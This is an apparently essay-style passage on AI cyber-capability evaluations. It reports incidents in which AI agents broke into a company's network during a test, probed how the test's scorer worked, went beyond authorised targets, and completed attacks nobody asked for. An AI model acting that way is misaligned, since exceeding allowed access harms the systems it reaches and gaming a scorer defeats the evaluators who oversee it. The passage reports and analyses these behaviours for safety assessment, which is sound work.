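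In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Breaking into a network doesn't usually require new computing theory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a later test, based on this incident, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and Astra never did. But in September, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

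A lack of creativity would still rule out some dangers. A system that couldn't create explanations wouldn't invent a weapon based on unknown physics, and people might find a defence it couldn't get around if they had enough time. But knowing what a particular system's training rewarded and what it can access is more useful for judging its safety than knowing whether it could have discovered relativity.
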